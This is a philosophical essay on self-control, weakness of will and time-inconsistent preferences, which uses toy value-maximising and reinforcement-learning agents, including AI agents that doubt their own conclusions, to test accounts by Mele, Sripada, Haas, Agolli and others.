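An agent that learned its policy directly is harder to classify. Its action probabilities resemble tendencies to attempt each action, but the agent need not compare values to produce them. Saying that it "values most" its most probable action may only restate that the action is the most probable.

### What has to go

In *The Willpower Paradox*, the psychologists Goschke and Job (2023) present a similar three-way choice. They argue that any coherent theory of self-control must abandon one of three common assumptions: that people recruit self-control intentionally, that a human being is a unitary agent, or that self-control consists in overriding the currently strongest desire. They seem to assume something like the law of desire, since a theorist who rejected the law outright could keep all three.

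Kennett and Smith give up the assumption that people exercise self-control intentionally, and Sripada gives up the assumption that the agent is unitary. Mele's view is harder to place, but it comes closest to giving up the idea that self-control overrides the strongest desire, since he thinks self-control succeeds by making the unwanted desire no longer the strongest.

### Control that is not an action

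In Kennett and Smith's example, Frog and Toad are eating cookies. They want to be healthy more than they want immediate pleasure, and they know the cookies bring only pleasure. If they were fully rational in choosing means to their ends, they would stop. But the cookies are in front of them and smell good, whereas their future health is remote, so their strongest desire is to keep eating. Then they find themselves thinking of the cookies as lumps of fat and imagining the fat curdling in their stomachs, and their desire to eat fades.

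They did not summon this thought intentionally. To do so, they would have needed a stronger desire to summon it than to eat, and the same puzzle would have arisen. It simply occurred to them, perhaps because it is in their nature or because they had trained themselves to have such thoughts. Shame could have the same effect. Kennett and Smith concluded that *all* synchronic self-control is passive in this way.

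Nobody disputes that such thoughts help people control themselves. The objection is that people also seem to control themselves actively. Sripada imagines Frog telling himself to push the urge out of his mind and squash it with all his might. It would be strange for Frog to command himself to do something he cannot do intentionally, or for a passive process to feel like hard work. People can usually tell active mental processes from passive ones, as when they compare adding up large numbers with daydreaming. Feelings are not decisive evidence about how the mind works, but Kennett and Smith need to explain why these feelings would be misleading. Kennett later accepted that synchronic self-control can be an action.

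A value-maximising agent could easily implement the passive kind. Suppose the gym agent underestimates the benefits of exercise at 10, so exercising has a value of −7 and the agent is about to go home. A background process then re-estimates the benefits at 30, the value rises to 11, and the agent exercises. It never chose to run this process, and it takes the highest-valued action at every moment.

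A process that corrects the agent's decisions counts as self-control only if it responds to the kind of conflict Frog and Toad are in, where something close at hand has distorted the agent's estimates. If it ran at random, it would be as likely to interrupt a good decision as a bad one. The agent might have trained itself to respond to such conflicts, in which case its self-control would depend on what it did in advance.

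### Ian and the television

Mele thinks that people can also control themselves by acting. In his example, Ian has finished his meal and judges that he ought to get back to work, but he is enjoying a golf tournament on television. He decides to watch until the next commercial break, but keeps watching after it. Then he tells himself, "Get off your butt, Ian, and paint that shed!" and turns off the set and goes out to the shed.

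Ian can't watch television and paint the shed at the same time, so his desires to do them compete directly. But he can give himself an order while watching television. His desire to give the order competes only with a desire not to give it, which may be weak. So Ian keeps watching, as he most wants to, and also gives the order. The order then changes which of his desires is strongest.

Ian would give the order as a means to painting the shed, and keep quiet as a means to watching television. The obvious objection is that if he wants to watch television more than he wants to paint, he should also want to keep quiet more than he wants to give the order. Mele accepts that this would follow if people always wanted the means to an end as strongly as the end itself, but he denies that they always do. When Ian thinks of giving the order, he may be picturing his wife's surprise at the freshly painted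 shed and paying little attention to the television he would miss.

Sripada thinks Mele's explanation is backwards. Vivid pictures and narrow attention kept Ian on the couch, yet Mele also uses them to explain how he got up. People ordinarily think self-control involves considering more than what seems attractive at the moment.

The same difficulty prevents a value-maximising agent with accurate values from doing what Ian does. Suppose an agent in his place values watching the rest of the tournament at 5 and getting back to work at 4, and would get back to work if it ordered itself to. The value of an action includes the value of everything that follows from it, so giving the order is worth about 4 and keeping quiet is worth 5, and the agent keeps quiet. Such an agent prefers the means to an outcome as strongly as it prefers the outcome, which Mele has to deny in Ian's case.

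An agent with inaccurate values could give the order. It might value watching while giving the order at 5.2 because it has never learned that the order leads to switching off the set. It would then take its highest-valued action and afterwards find that its values had changed. If work really was the better choice, the agent reached it only because two mistakes cancelled out: it overvalued the tournament and failed to foresee what the order would do. A designer could not rely on this, since an agent that predicted the order's effects more accurately but still overvalued watching would lose its self-control.

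Sripada also objects that Mele's kind of self-control always accompanies some action on behalf of the temptation. He contrasts Ian with Mike, who has been terrified of blond Labradors since one bit him as a child. Mike is sitting on his boss's sofa when such a dog walks up and paws at his legs. He has a powerful desire to flee but judges that this would create a scene, so with great effort he stays where he is until his boss takes the dog away several minutes later. As Sripada describes the case, Mike's strongest desire throughout is to flee, yet he never begins to do so.

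Mele replies that this is not quite his view. He thinks a person can exercise self-control without also giving in to the temptation, because acting on a desire takes time. He imagines Fred, who has a cookie in his hand and most wants to eat it at once. Fred may have time to say "Stop!" to himself before he starts eating. Similarly, a driver about to turn left can hold back when a dog runs into the road. But Mele does think that if Fred stops himself, eating the cookie is no longer his strongest desire. He would say the same about Mike, who could stay on the sofa for several minutes only if his self-control had made staying his strongest motivation.

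### A divided mind

Sripada's own solution divides the mind into two motivational systems. The *deliberative* system weighs all the considerations and produces desires that match its conclusion. The *emotional* system, which includes cravings and drives like hunger, responds quickly to particular features of a situation, such as the presence of a dog. Its desires often persist after the person has judged that she shouldn't act on them.

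In this account, willpower is an action that only the deliberative system can initiate. Mike's desire to flee is emotional, so it doesn't affect whether he uses willpower, although it may affect whether he succeeds. To use willpower, he needs only a deliberative desire to resist that is stronger than any deliberative desire not to. Once he uses it, regulatory processes suppress the emotional desire or stop it from producing an action.

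A defender of the law of desire can object that the stronger desire has still won, because if Mike's wish to stay can engage these regulatory processes, their power should count as part of its strength. Sripada replies that when a man presses a button to make a forklift lift a heavy load, the power to lift belongs to the forklift and not to his desire. Similarly, suppose that Sally resists the pie on Monday, but on Tuesday somebody slips her a pill that weakens only her regulatory processes, and she gives in despite trying just as hard. It would be odd to say that her desire to stay on the diet was weaker on Tuesday.

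The example shows that the outcome can depend on something other than the strengths of the competing desires, but not that the weaker desire prevails while the stronger one keeps its full strength. Regulation can work by weakening the desire it is directed against.

Mele is open to the possibility that Sripada is right, but doubts that the two systems are as separate as the account requires. In one of his examples, a boy called Bruce has agreed to break into a house with friends, although he judges it best not to. He masters his fear and picks the lock. Bruce seems to use willpower against his considered judgement, so willpower cannot belong only to the part of the mind that produces such judgements. Mele also sees no reason why a craving could not weaken a person's desire to resist it. He adds that Sripada could give up both claims about separateness and still hold that people can act against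 their strongest desire.

Sripada's evidence that people actually resist their strongest desire comes from exposure therapy. A patient called Paul was so afraid of heights that he turned down his dream job because the only way to reach the office was by glass elevator. After a dozen sessions, he climbed down the fire escape of a tall building in a harness. Patients in such sessions often rate their distress above 80 out of 100. Sripada infers that Paul's strongest desire throughout the climb was to get away.

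Mele points out that Paul would never have attempted the climb before his therapy, so a good deal has changed. Patients also learn in therapy that a pounding heart need not mean danger, so their distress is a poor measure of how strongly they are motivated to withdraw. If motivation could be measured exactly, the evidence would fit a score of 51 for taking the next step and 49 for not taking it just as well as the reverse.

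The philosopher Randolph Clarke proposed looking for other signs. He imagines Abe, who judges one option better but by all signs wants another more. Changes in Abe's brain then help cause him to do what he judges better. If Abe still feels just as tempted by the other option, daydreams about it as often and reports no change in the relative strengths of his desires, Clarke thinks this is excellent, though not conclusive, evidence that he acted on the weaker desire. Mele replies that most of this evidence seems to come from after the action, so it may reveal little about Abe's motivation at the time. He adapts the case to a man who daydreams about the beach while doing yard work and tells a neighbour that he wants to leave for the beach more than he wants to keep working. Even then, the fact that he keeps working is evidence that he wants to work more, and it is unclear which evidence is better.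 As things stand, the examples of Mike and Paul do not refute the law of desire.

The question would be easier to settle for an artificial agent. Suppose that an agent in Mike's position has two sets of values and normally takes the action with the higher total. The emotional set gives 10 to fleeing and 0 to staying, and the deliberative set gives 0 to fleeing and 6 to staying, so fleeing is ahead by 10 to 6. But the agent also has a suppressor that takes 5 off any emotional value, and whether it switches on depends only on the deliberative values. Staying has the higher deliberative value, so the suppressor comes on and staying wins by 6 to 5. If the dog were more frightening and fleeing started at 12, the suppressor would still come on, but the agent would flee. The agent would also flee if its desires were unchanged but a fault reduced the suppressor's effect from 5 to 2, which corresponds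 to Sally's case on Tuesday.

When this agent stays, it takes the action with the highest total at the moment of selection, so it still maximises value in its final choice. It fits Mele's description, because its strongest motivation has shifted. To fit Sripada's description of Mike, it would have to leave the total for fleeing at 10 but stop that total from producing an action, which would break the rule of taking the highest-valued available action. The rule would still hold if the block counted as removing fleeing from the available actions, but then the agent could not flee, and the dispute concerns people who could have done what they most wanted.

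Sripada's list of strategies people use covers both designs. A gambler who pictures the casino as a smoky dungeon makes himself want to gamble less. Someone with a severe itch may want to scratch as much as ever but hold his hand still. Either way, the agent needs more than one source of values. Julia Haas's reply to the puzzle, which draws on reinforcement learning, also relies on several evaluating systems. Others think no such division is necessary. Watzl, in *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, explains self-control through attention, which people also use to guide their actions when nothing tempts them.

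### Tied desires

*Equal Desires and Self-Control* questions an assumption that Kennett and Smith, Mele and Sripada all seem to share, that a person's strongest desire must be stronger than all the others. Two desires can be equally strong. If Sally wants the pie exactly as much as she wants to stay on her diet, she can refuse the pie and still do something she most wants to do. She then resists one of her strongest desires without violating the law of desire.

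The proposal uses a result from computer science to argue that ties are possible whenever someone tries to decide. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) starts from the old problem of an ass that stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport places the bales at positions 0 and 1 and assumes that the ass's position at any later time depends continuously on where it started. An ass that starts at either bale stays there. By continuity, for any time limit there must be some starting point from which the ass is still between the bales when the time is up. Lamport's notes on the paper give the everyday example of a driver who, for a fraction of a second, cannot decide whether to stop at a light that has just turned yellow.

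This argument shows that a balanced starting point exists, but not that people are often at it. Most temptations do not look like ties. Sally's difficulty was supposed to be that she wanted the pie *more*, and Mike would have to remain balanced between fleeing and staying for several minutes while the dog pawed at him. So the proposal describes a possible kind of self-control but probably leaves out most of the cases that made self-control puzzling.

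When two actions share the highest value, a value-maximising agent's choice rule permits either, so a designer can add a tie-break in favour of whatever the agent planned earlier. In the gym example, exercising and going home are both worth 0 to an agent already inside if γ is exactly 8/15, since −16 + 30 × 8/15 = 0. With the tie-break, an agent that had planned to exercise would do so. If γ were slightly lower, it would go home even if it had planned to exercise. The tie-break only decides between actions the agent values equally, so it can never hold the agent to a plan that the agent has come to value less than an alternative.

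### Self-control without better judgement

Koi defines self-control as what an agent does to align her behaviour with her intention despite a competing motivation. He calls this definition "value-deflationist" because it applies whether or not she thinks the intention is a good one. He rejects the assumption, made in most accounts, that people use self-control in support of what they judge best.

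Bruce's burglary then counts as self-control like any other. So does the behaviour of Jenny, an injured athlete who has decided it would be best to retire but keeps to her painful training and strict diet. Koi also attributes self-control to people who have no view about which option is best. Andy has time for only one chore and considers the laundry and the dishes equally worthwhile. He decides on the dishes, feels drawn to the laundry on his way to the kitchen, and coaxes himself to stick with the dishes. Joanna is furious with her husband for inviting his racist cousin to stay. She believes he deserves to be yelled at, but also that yelling would hurt him and that hurting him is bad. She cannot rank the two options, and holds herself back without knowing whether this is right.

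A critic could argue that everyone in these cases is following their better judgement. Perhaps Bruce values showing courage most, and Andy's real aim is to stop dithering. Koi answers that, with enough imagination, one can redescribe any example this way, and in either direction. One could say that a dieter who refuses cake really values the cake more and is giving in to social pressure. A value invented to fit the behaviour cannot explain it, which is also the problem with the reward function that makes every policy optimal.

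Koi argues that self-control is harder for someone like Andy than for an ordinary dieter. Judging an option better gives the dieter some motivation to choose it, and she can remind herself of her reasons, but Andy has neither of these aids. This matters for people with conditions such as depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, who may have trouble both ranking their options and sticking to what they decide.

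The definition does not by itself solve Kennett and Smith's puzzle, because Koi deliberately leaves open which mechanisms produce self-control, and an explanation of how someone defeats her strongest desire would have to come from the mechanism. But the definition requires only a competing motivation, which need not be the strongest, so self-control in his sense is possible even if the law of desire is true.

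A value-maximising agent can therefore have it, if the agent stores its intentions and they affect its values. Suppose such an agent values each of Andy's chores at 3. Once it decides to do the dishes, the stored intention adds 0.5 to the value of that option. On the way to the kitchen, something draws its attention to the laundry and adds 0.2 to the value of doing the laundry instead. The agent still does the dishes, because 3.5 is more than 3.2. If the laundry had gained 0.6, the agent would have changed its mind.

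## Agents with more than one evaluating system

The agents with two sets of values in the previous sections were thought experiments, but many neuroscientists think that people and other animals have several systems that evaluate the same options by different methods. The philosopher Julia Haas has used this view to argue that weakness of will is possible and, in a later paper, that synchronic self-control is impossible.

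### Three ways to compute a value

Haas (2014), in her doctoral thesis *Weakness of Will*, describes three such systems, which she calls controllers.

The *deliberative* controller, known in reinforcement learning as model-based, looks ahead. From experience it learns the probability T(s,a,s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R that the agent receives. It then searches through possible sequences of actions, as a chess player does, and computes

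Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) max Q(s′,a′).

The sum runs over the states that might come next, and "max" means the agent assumes it will take the best action in each. The gym agent did this when it valued exercising at 11. A deliberative agent can use new information at once, but searching takes a lot of computation. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 810,000 sequences.

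The *habitual*, or model-free, controller doesn't look ahead. It stores a value for each action in each state and corrects it after each experience:

new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the agent learns. The outcome includes the value the agent has stored for the state it reaches next. Suppose a habitual gym agent with α at 0.5 has learned that a workout is worth 11, and the benefits then fall from 30 to 10. A workout now yields −16 + 0.9 × 10 = −7. A deliberative agent that heard about the change would go home. The habitual agent exercises on its first two visits after the change, which lowers its stored value to 2 and then to −2.5, and goes home on the third.

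Experiments on rats suggest that animals use both methods. As Haas (2018) reports in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for a reward and then paired the reward with a noxious substance. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with longer training kept pressing. The usual interpretation is that pressing had become a habit in the second group.

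The *Pavlovian*, or hardwired, controller produces built-in responses, mainly approaching what predicts reward and withdrawing from what predicts harm. It learns values for states rather than actions. Each value is an average over whatever the agent might do in that state, so it cannot show that a particular response is making things worse. Pigeons, for example, will keep pecking at a switch even when every peck cancels their food.

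Researchers disagree about how much of human behaviour this scheme explains. In the Brains Blog discussion of weakness of will, the psychologist Agnes Moors points to a series of five attempts to instil habits in people, all of which failed. She thinks that most conflicts of self-control are between two goals, such as a smoker's health and her relief from stress, rather than between a goal and a habit. An engineer could still build an agent with all three controllers, whether or not people have them.

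### Two ways to combine them

An agent whose systems favour different actions needs a process of *arbitration* to decide which one controls its behaviour. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that control goes to the system whose estimates are likely to be most accurate for the decision at hand. Search can produce errors because the agent's model of the situation is mistaken, or because the agent cannot search every branch and has to approximate. Stored values are poor in a new environment and out of date after a change. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's simulations, search was far better early on. If each system tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, the agent can compare those uncertainties before it chooses.

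Haas's thesis calls arbitration a "gray box". Something must regulate the competition between the systems, but it is unclear whether Daw and colleagues found the right rule or how a brain would carry it out.

The alternative is to add the systems' outputs. Dayan, Niv and colleagues took this approach in 2006 to explain how Pavlovian responses interfere with learned ones. Suppose a pigeon has learned that pecking a switch is worth 0 and holding back is worth 2, but the sight of the switch adds 3 to the value of pecking. Pecking now totals 3 against 2 for holding back, so the pigeon pecks and loses its food.

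*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, Haas's later paper, discusses an agent whose deliberative system prefers option O while its habitual system prefers option Q. Suppose deliberation rates O at 8 and Q at 5, with an accuracy of 0.6, and habit rates O at 4 and Q at 7, with an accuracy of 0.9.

| Rule | O | Q | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most accurate system takes control | 4 | 7 | Q |
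| The agent adds the outputs | 8 + 4 = 12 | 5 + 7 = 12 | either |
| The agent weights the outputs by accuracy and adds them | 4.8 + 3.6 = 8.4 | 3.0 + 6.3 = 9.3 | Q |

A stronger preference for O in deliberation can change what the agent does if the systems' ratings are weighted and added. If deliberation rated O at 10, the weighted total for O would be 9.6, and the agent would do O. But if the most accurate system takes control, the agent does Q even if deliberation rates O at 1,000, because control depends only on accuracy.

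### How a habit can defeat a judgement

Haas uses the rule of Daw and colleagues to explain weakness of will. She assumes a person's judgement about what is best comes from the deliberative system. The person can therefore judge one option better but take another when arbitration gives control to a different system. The agent in the table does this when it judges O better but chooses Q.

One of Haas's examples comes from Davidson, who describes lying in bed and realising that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He concludes that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. On Haas's account, the situation is so familiar that the habitual system has a high accuracy rating, even though it is wrong this time. In her 2018 paper, Haas adds that such weakness should correct itself, because the habitual system learns from bad results, as the gym agent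 did by its third visit.

A different kind of weakness occurs when a Pavlovian response interferes with the search itself. Quentin Huys and colleagues had people move between six squares, planning two to eight moves ahead, with some moves gaining money and others losing it. They tended to ignore, or *prune*, sequences that began with a large loss. In two of the three groups, this cost them money, because later gains would have made up for the loss. About 40% also accepted a 20-cent loss on their final move, when no later gain could make up for it. The same move had often led to a large gain earlier in the game, and the researchers suspected that it had become attractive in itself.

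Haas applies this to Austin's second helping of ice cream. She suggests that the ice cream is so appealing that his decision system prunes the option of not eating it, which would explain how he can give in calmly. But if he no longer considers abstaining, it isn't obvious that he still judges it better. In reply to a similar objection, Haas says that people may remain aware of options that their decision systems have pruned. If so, the judgement must exist outside the search, and Haas would have to explain where.

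### Why strong desires are easier to control than the strongest

In her later paper, Haas replaces the idea of a person's strongest desire with that of the option valued most by whichever system gains control through arbitration. The person then acts on that valuation unless something malfunctions, so on her account nobody can resist their strongest desire.

The agent in the table might seem to be a counterexample, because it does Q even though deliberation gives O an 8, the highest rating from either system. Haas answers that arbitration deactivates the losing systems before they finish their evaluations, so O is no longer the agent's most highly valued option when it acts.

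Haas does allow that people can control very strong desires. Suppose that a Pavlovian system rates eating a cookie at 20 and abstaining at 0, with an accuracy of 0.5. Deliberation rates eating at 2 and abstaining at 6, with an accuracy of 0.8. Deliberation takes control because it is more accurate, however intense the craving, and the agent abstains. If the agent instead added the ratings, weighted by accuracy, eating would score 11.6 and abstaining 4.8, so it would eat. The kind of self-control that Haas allows for therefore depends on the arbitration rule, and an agent that added its systems' outputs would often lack it.

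Haas thinks that people control themselves best when they understand how arbitration works and plan accordingly. Their plans need not rely on deliberation. The philosopher Zina Ward points out in the Brains Blog discussion that careful thought at the moment of temptation gives people a chance to rationalise. Someone who wants to eat vegetarian food does better to look only at the vegetarian dishes on the menu. Likewise, the agent in the table could practise O until its habitual system rated O above Q. The habitual system would still be in control, but the agent would do what it judged best.

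### What happens to the losing verdict

Haas's case against synchronic self-control doesn't depend on the losing systems switching off. Suppose deliberation keeps running and still rates O at 8 while the agent does Q. If the strength of a desire is its power to produce action, as Mele holds, then a rating with no control over action is not a strong desire, however high the number. The agent therefore does what it is most strongly motivated to do, whether one system controls its action or it adds the systems' outputs and acts on the highest total.

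Switching off the systems that lose also creates a difficulty for Haas's explanation of weakness of will. A weak-willed agent must still hold its better judgement when it acts, and Haas describes a person who recognises that one option is preferable while feeling herself choose another. If the deliberative system has already shut down, the agent must retain that recognition in some other form. The two papers are compatible if the agent remembers the conclusion that the deliberative system reached before it stopped evaluating. The remembered conclusion would then be the better judgement, and the habitual system would supply the motivation.

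The evidence doesn't settle whether a system that loses the competition to control a choice stops influencing it. Daw and colleagues reported in 2011 that both deliberative and habitual values influenced people's choices, which fits a mixture of the two at least as well as a contest with one winner. Haas's later paper allows for some interaction between the systems, since deliberation may help to train habits, but places it before the moment of decision.

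Some philosophers doubt that a judgement ever persists in the way akrasia requires. In the Brains Blog discussion, Neil Levy accepts that people act against judgements they hold in the background, but sees no reason to believe that they act against a judgement they are conscious of at the time. In his view, people have only indirect access to their own mental states, so their reports of acting against a conscious judgement are weak evidence. Sripada replies with the case of a smoker who has had a terrible day. He thinks about his young son, concludes that he shouldn't have a cigarette, and lights one. His conclusion came from conscious reasoning, but his mood and craving also influenced his decision, so the two could easily differ without him changing his mind. The case makes it plausible that people act against a conscious judgement, but doesn't prove that they do.

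Even if the verdict survives, the agent may not be weak-willed. Ward describes someone who sets out for a friend's birthday party but drives towards work on autopilot. Habit has taken over from deliberation, but the driver is absent-minded rather than weak-willed. One of Haas's examples seems to be of this kind. After giving a talk in a city where he used to live, the neuroscientist David Redish drove towards his old home instead of the house where he was staying, and noticed only when he reached his old street. He would have been akratic only if he had known where he was going and thought it a mistake as he drove.

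Arbitration by accuracy also makes weakness of will look somewhat like compulsion, because whichever system takes control prevails however strongly deliberation opposes it. Haas's 2018 paper answers that the habitual system is the agent's own, so there is no reason to expect the agent to *feel* compelled. But a person can be compelled without feeling it. An agent that added its systems' outputs would fit the idea of weakness better, since in the example it would do O if deliberation rated O above 9.5. An agent that deliberated longer when more was at stake would also fit better, if the extra search made deliberation accurate enough to take control.

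### Keeping a conclusion one judges unjustified

The same separation can occur between an agent's beliefs and its assessment of them. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Eno Agolli imagines an AI agent that examines a software library and correctly reasons that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator identifies no error, and this time the warning is misleading. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion.

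A designer could prevent this with a *veto*, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects. The best argument for a veto is that an agent should follow warnings that are usually right if it can't tell the good ones from the bad. Agolli agrees, but thinks an AI agent may be able to tell them apart in a way that its self-assessment cannot use.

He works through 1,000 cases in which the agent has received a warning. The agent's reasoning was defective in 900 of them and sound in 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns 1 point, keeping a defective one loses 1, and giving up a conclusion scores 0. An agent that always gives up its conclusion therefore scores 0, and one that always keeps it scores −800. If an internal signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones, an agent that keeps its conclusion only when the signal is present keeps 95 sound conclusions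 and 45 defective ones, and scores 50.

The self-assessment can't detect this signal, but it has separate evidence, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed inference. Of the 140 conclusions the agent keeps, it approves 39, of which 38 are sound, and rejects 101, of which 57 are sound and 44 defective. Giving it a veto would remove all 101 and lower the score from 50 to 37, even though it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases overall. It does badly on the 101 because they are the cases where it disagrees with a process that is usually right to keep a conclusion.

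The rejections are still useful. Suppose the agent scores its reports in the same way, but can give up 0.2 points to check whether the reasoning behind a conclusion was sound before reporting it. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked earns 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them and reporting only the sound ones earns 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would lower their score from 37 to 30.2. The agent should therefore discard none of the 140 conclusions outright and check only those it judges unjustified.

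Under the principle Agolli calls *Comparative Authority*, when an agent's self-assessment rejects a conclusion, the agent has reason to scrutinise that conclusion, but not necessarily to withdraw it. A designer should let the self-assessment force withdrawals only if there is evidence that this would help the agent better distinguish sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The self-assessment must also be open to correction, but it must not simply approve whatever the agent believes.

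An agent's disagreement with itself doesn't show which side to correct. Agolli contrasts the software case with an auditing agent that sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in that ledger aren't unique, so the agent's self-assessment correctly finds the conclusion unsupported, and in this case the agent should give up the conclusion. Rewarding an agent for agreement between its conclusions and its self-assessments could therefore make it worse, because it could reach agreement by changing whichever was right.

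The example shows that a veto can do harm, but the result depends on numbers that Agolli chose. When nine warnings in ten are right, following the signal is better than giving up every conclusion only if the signal is more than nine times as common in sound cases as in defective ones. In the example it is 19 times as common. Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured such a signal in a real system.

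### Whether both states belong to one agent

A sceptic could say that the software agent has no conflicting attitudes, only two processes with different outputs. Agolli accepts that giving inconsistent answers to two prompts doesn't by itself make a language model akratic. The agent's conclusion counts as a belief only if the agent relies on it in further reasoning and acts on it. The negative assessment counts as a judgement only if it affects how the agent qualifies its reports and whether the agent asks for verification.

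He proposes a test with two interventions. Changing the internal signal while leaving the warning alone should affect whether the agent keeps its conclusion, but not how it assesses that conclusion. Changing the evaluator's record while the signal stays strong should affect the assessment, but not whether the agent keeps the conclusion. If both results occurred, they would be evidence that the agent has two states with separate grounds rather than one attitude it expresses inconsistently.

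However, two separate agents in one system could also pass this test. Better evidence that the states belong to a single agent is that they contribute to the same activity, as when the agent builds on its conclusion but, because of its own doubts, has it checked before publishing. Agolli's advice to designers doesn't depend on whose states they are, because a veto can discard good conclusions whether they belong to an agent or to one of its components.

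### From belief to action

When an agent has both habit and deliberation, the general reliability of one doesn't justify designing the agent to follow it whenever the two conflict. For example, a commuter's usual route might be best on 950 days out of 1,000 and closed on the other 50. Habit picks the right route 950 times. Deliberation picks it only 850 times, because it often misjudges the traffic, but it is right on 45 of the 50 days when the road is closed. If the commuter goes by overall accuracy, she always follows habit and is right 950 times. If she follows deliberation only when the road is closed, she is right 995 times. Arbitration between the two should therefore depend on their accuracy in the kind of case at hand. Habitual weakness of will occurs when habit's good overall record hides a recent change.

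But an agent permitted to keep a belief isn't necessarily permitted to act on it. Agolli says that a negative self-assessment can have more authority over risky actions than over beliefs. The software agent may keep believing that the function is dangerous while marking the finding as contested or postponing a step that it couldn't undo. The diner choosing between dessert and sleep can't compromise this way, because postponing dessert means skipping it for now, which is what is in dispute.

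Agolli's argument also assumes there is a fact about whether the reasoning was sound. When two systems disagree about which road is open, one of them is mistaken, and the agent can learn which to trust. But systems can also disagree because one gives more weight to rewards that come soon. Both may predict the consequences correctly and still rank the options differently, so the agent cannot choose between them by comparing their accuracy.

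## Preferences that reverse as a reward comes near

An agent with a single evaluating system can also come to disagree with its earlier preference, because its ranking of two rewards may change as they approach. Suppose an agent will reach a choice point C in six days, where it can take 100 at once or wait one more day for 150. In the standard test of impatience, these are called the smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards. If the agent's ranking of them changes only because time has passed, it has undergone a *preference reversal*. Whether this happens depends on how the agent discounts delayed rewards.

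### Two ways to discount

The gym agent discounted *exponentially*, so a reward R that was D days away was worth

R × γ^D.

A *hyperbolic* discounter instead divides the reward by a number that grows steadily with the delay:

R / (1 + kD).

The constant k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k at 1, the agent at C compares 100 with 150/2 = 75 and takes the 100. Six days earlier, it compares 100/7, about 14.3, with 150/8 = 18.75 and prefers to wait for the 150. One day before C, the two options are equal in value, at 50 each. Until then the agent plans to wait, and after that it plans to take the 100.

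The ranking changes because the extra day reduces a reward's value by a larger fraction when the reward is near. At C, waiting one more day halves the value, while six days earlier the same extra day reduces it by only an eighth.

An exponential discounter with a daily factor of 0.6 also takes the 100 at C, where the 150 is worth 90. Six days earlier, it multiplies both figures by 0.6^6, or about 0.047, which gives 4.7 and 4.2, so it still prefers the 100. In general, an agent t days before C compares 100γ^t with 150γ^(t+1). Dividing both by γ^t leaves 100 and 150γ, so the preference doesn't depend on t. The agent always prefers the 150 if γ is above 2/3 and the 100 if γ is below 2/3.

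Hyperbolic discounting reverses the agent's preference during the six days before C only if the later reward is between about 114 and 200. If the later reward were 250, the agent would wait even at C, and if it were 110, the agent would already prefer the 100 six days before C.

People often show the hyperbolic pattern. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Most behavioural economists model this with a simpler function that David Laibson proposed in the 1990s. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, they favour it largely because it is tractable. The function combines exponential discounting with a fixed factor β, which multiplies the value of every reward that isn't immediate. With β at 0.6 and no other discounting, the agent at C values the earlier reward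 at 100 and the later one at 90, so it prefers the earlier one. At any time before C, it values them at 60 and 90, so it prefers the later one.

### Which agents keep their rankings

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that, among discount functions that depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only one that is consistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter reach his result by a more general route. They let the weight that an agent gives to a reward on day t depend on t and also on the day k when the agent does the weighing. Call this weight d(k,t). An agent is *time-consistent* if, in every environment, the plan it ranks highest on one day is still the plan it ranks highest later. They prove that this holds exactly when there is, for each k, a single number α(k) such that

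d(k,t) = α(k) × d(1,t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent may rescale its weights as it ages, but it must keep their proportions.

Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change how the agent ranks plans, which proves one half of the result. The other half uses a choice between rewards on two different days, in amounts that make the agent indifferent on day 1. If the ratio between the weights for those two days has changed by day k, the agent is no longer indifferent, so it isn't time-consistent.

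Strotz's result follows from this. If weights depend only on delay, each passing day gives every future reward the weight for a delay one day shorter. The ratios between the rewards' weights stay the same only if each day of delay multiplies the weight by the same fraction, γ.

When weights can depend on the date, other agents are consistent too. One that counts every reward before day 100 in full, and nothing afterwards, never changes its plans. But an agent that always counts the current step and the next one in full, and nothing beyond them, can keep putting off a reward until it gets nothing, because its horizon moves forward with each step. Lattimore and Hutter put such an agent in an environment where it can collect one reward, which grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step it decides to wait for the 2/3. At the second, the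 3/4 is within its horizon, so it waits again. It waits forever and receives nothing. An exponential discounter with γ at 0.9 decides at the start to collect at the third step, and does so.

Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have a moving horizon of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter note that this seldom causes serious problems, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

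### Naive and sophisticated agents

An inconsistent agent may or may not foresee its own reversals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the difference with Alice and Beth, two simulated hyperbolic discounters choosing where to eat. From a distance, both prefer the vegetarian café to the doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which goes past the doughnut shop, and stops there when she gets near it. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

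Alice is *naive*, because she plans as though she will keep weighing the options as she does now. Beth is *sophisticated*, because she predicts her later choices correctly. An agent evaluates a route by predicting what it will do at each point along the way, and the two types differ formally only in how they make that prediction. For a point five steps ahead, the naive agent works out what it would choose there if it still discounted every reward for five extra steps of delay. The sophisticated agent works out what it would choose with no extra delay, which is how it will in fact choose when it arrives.

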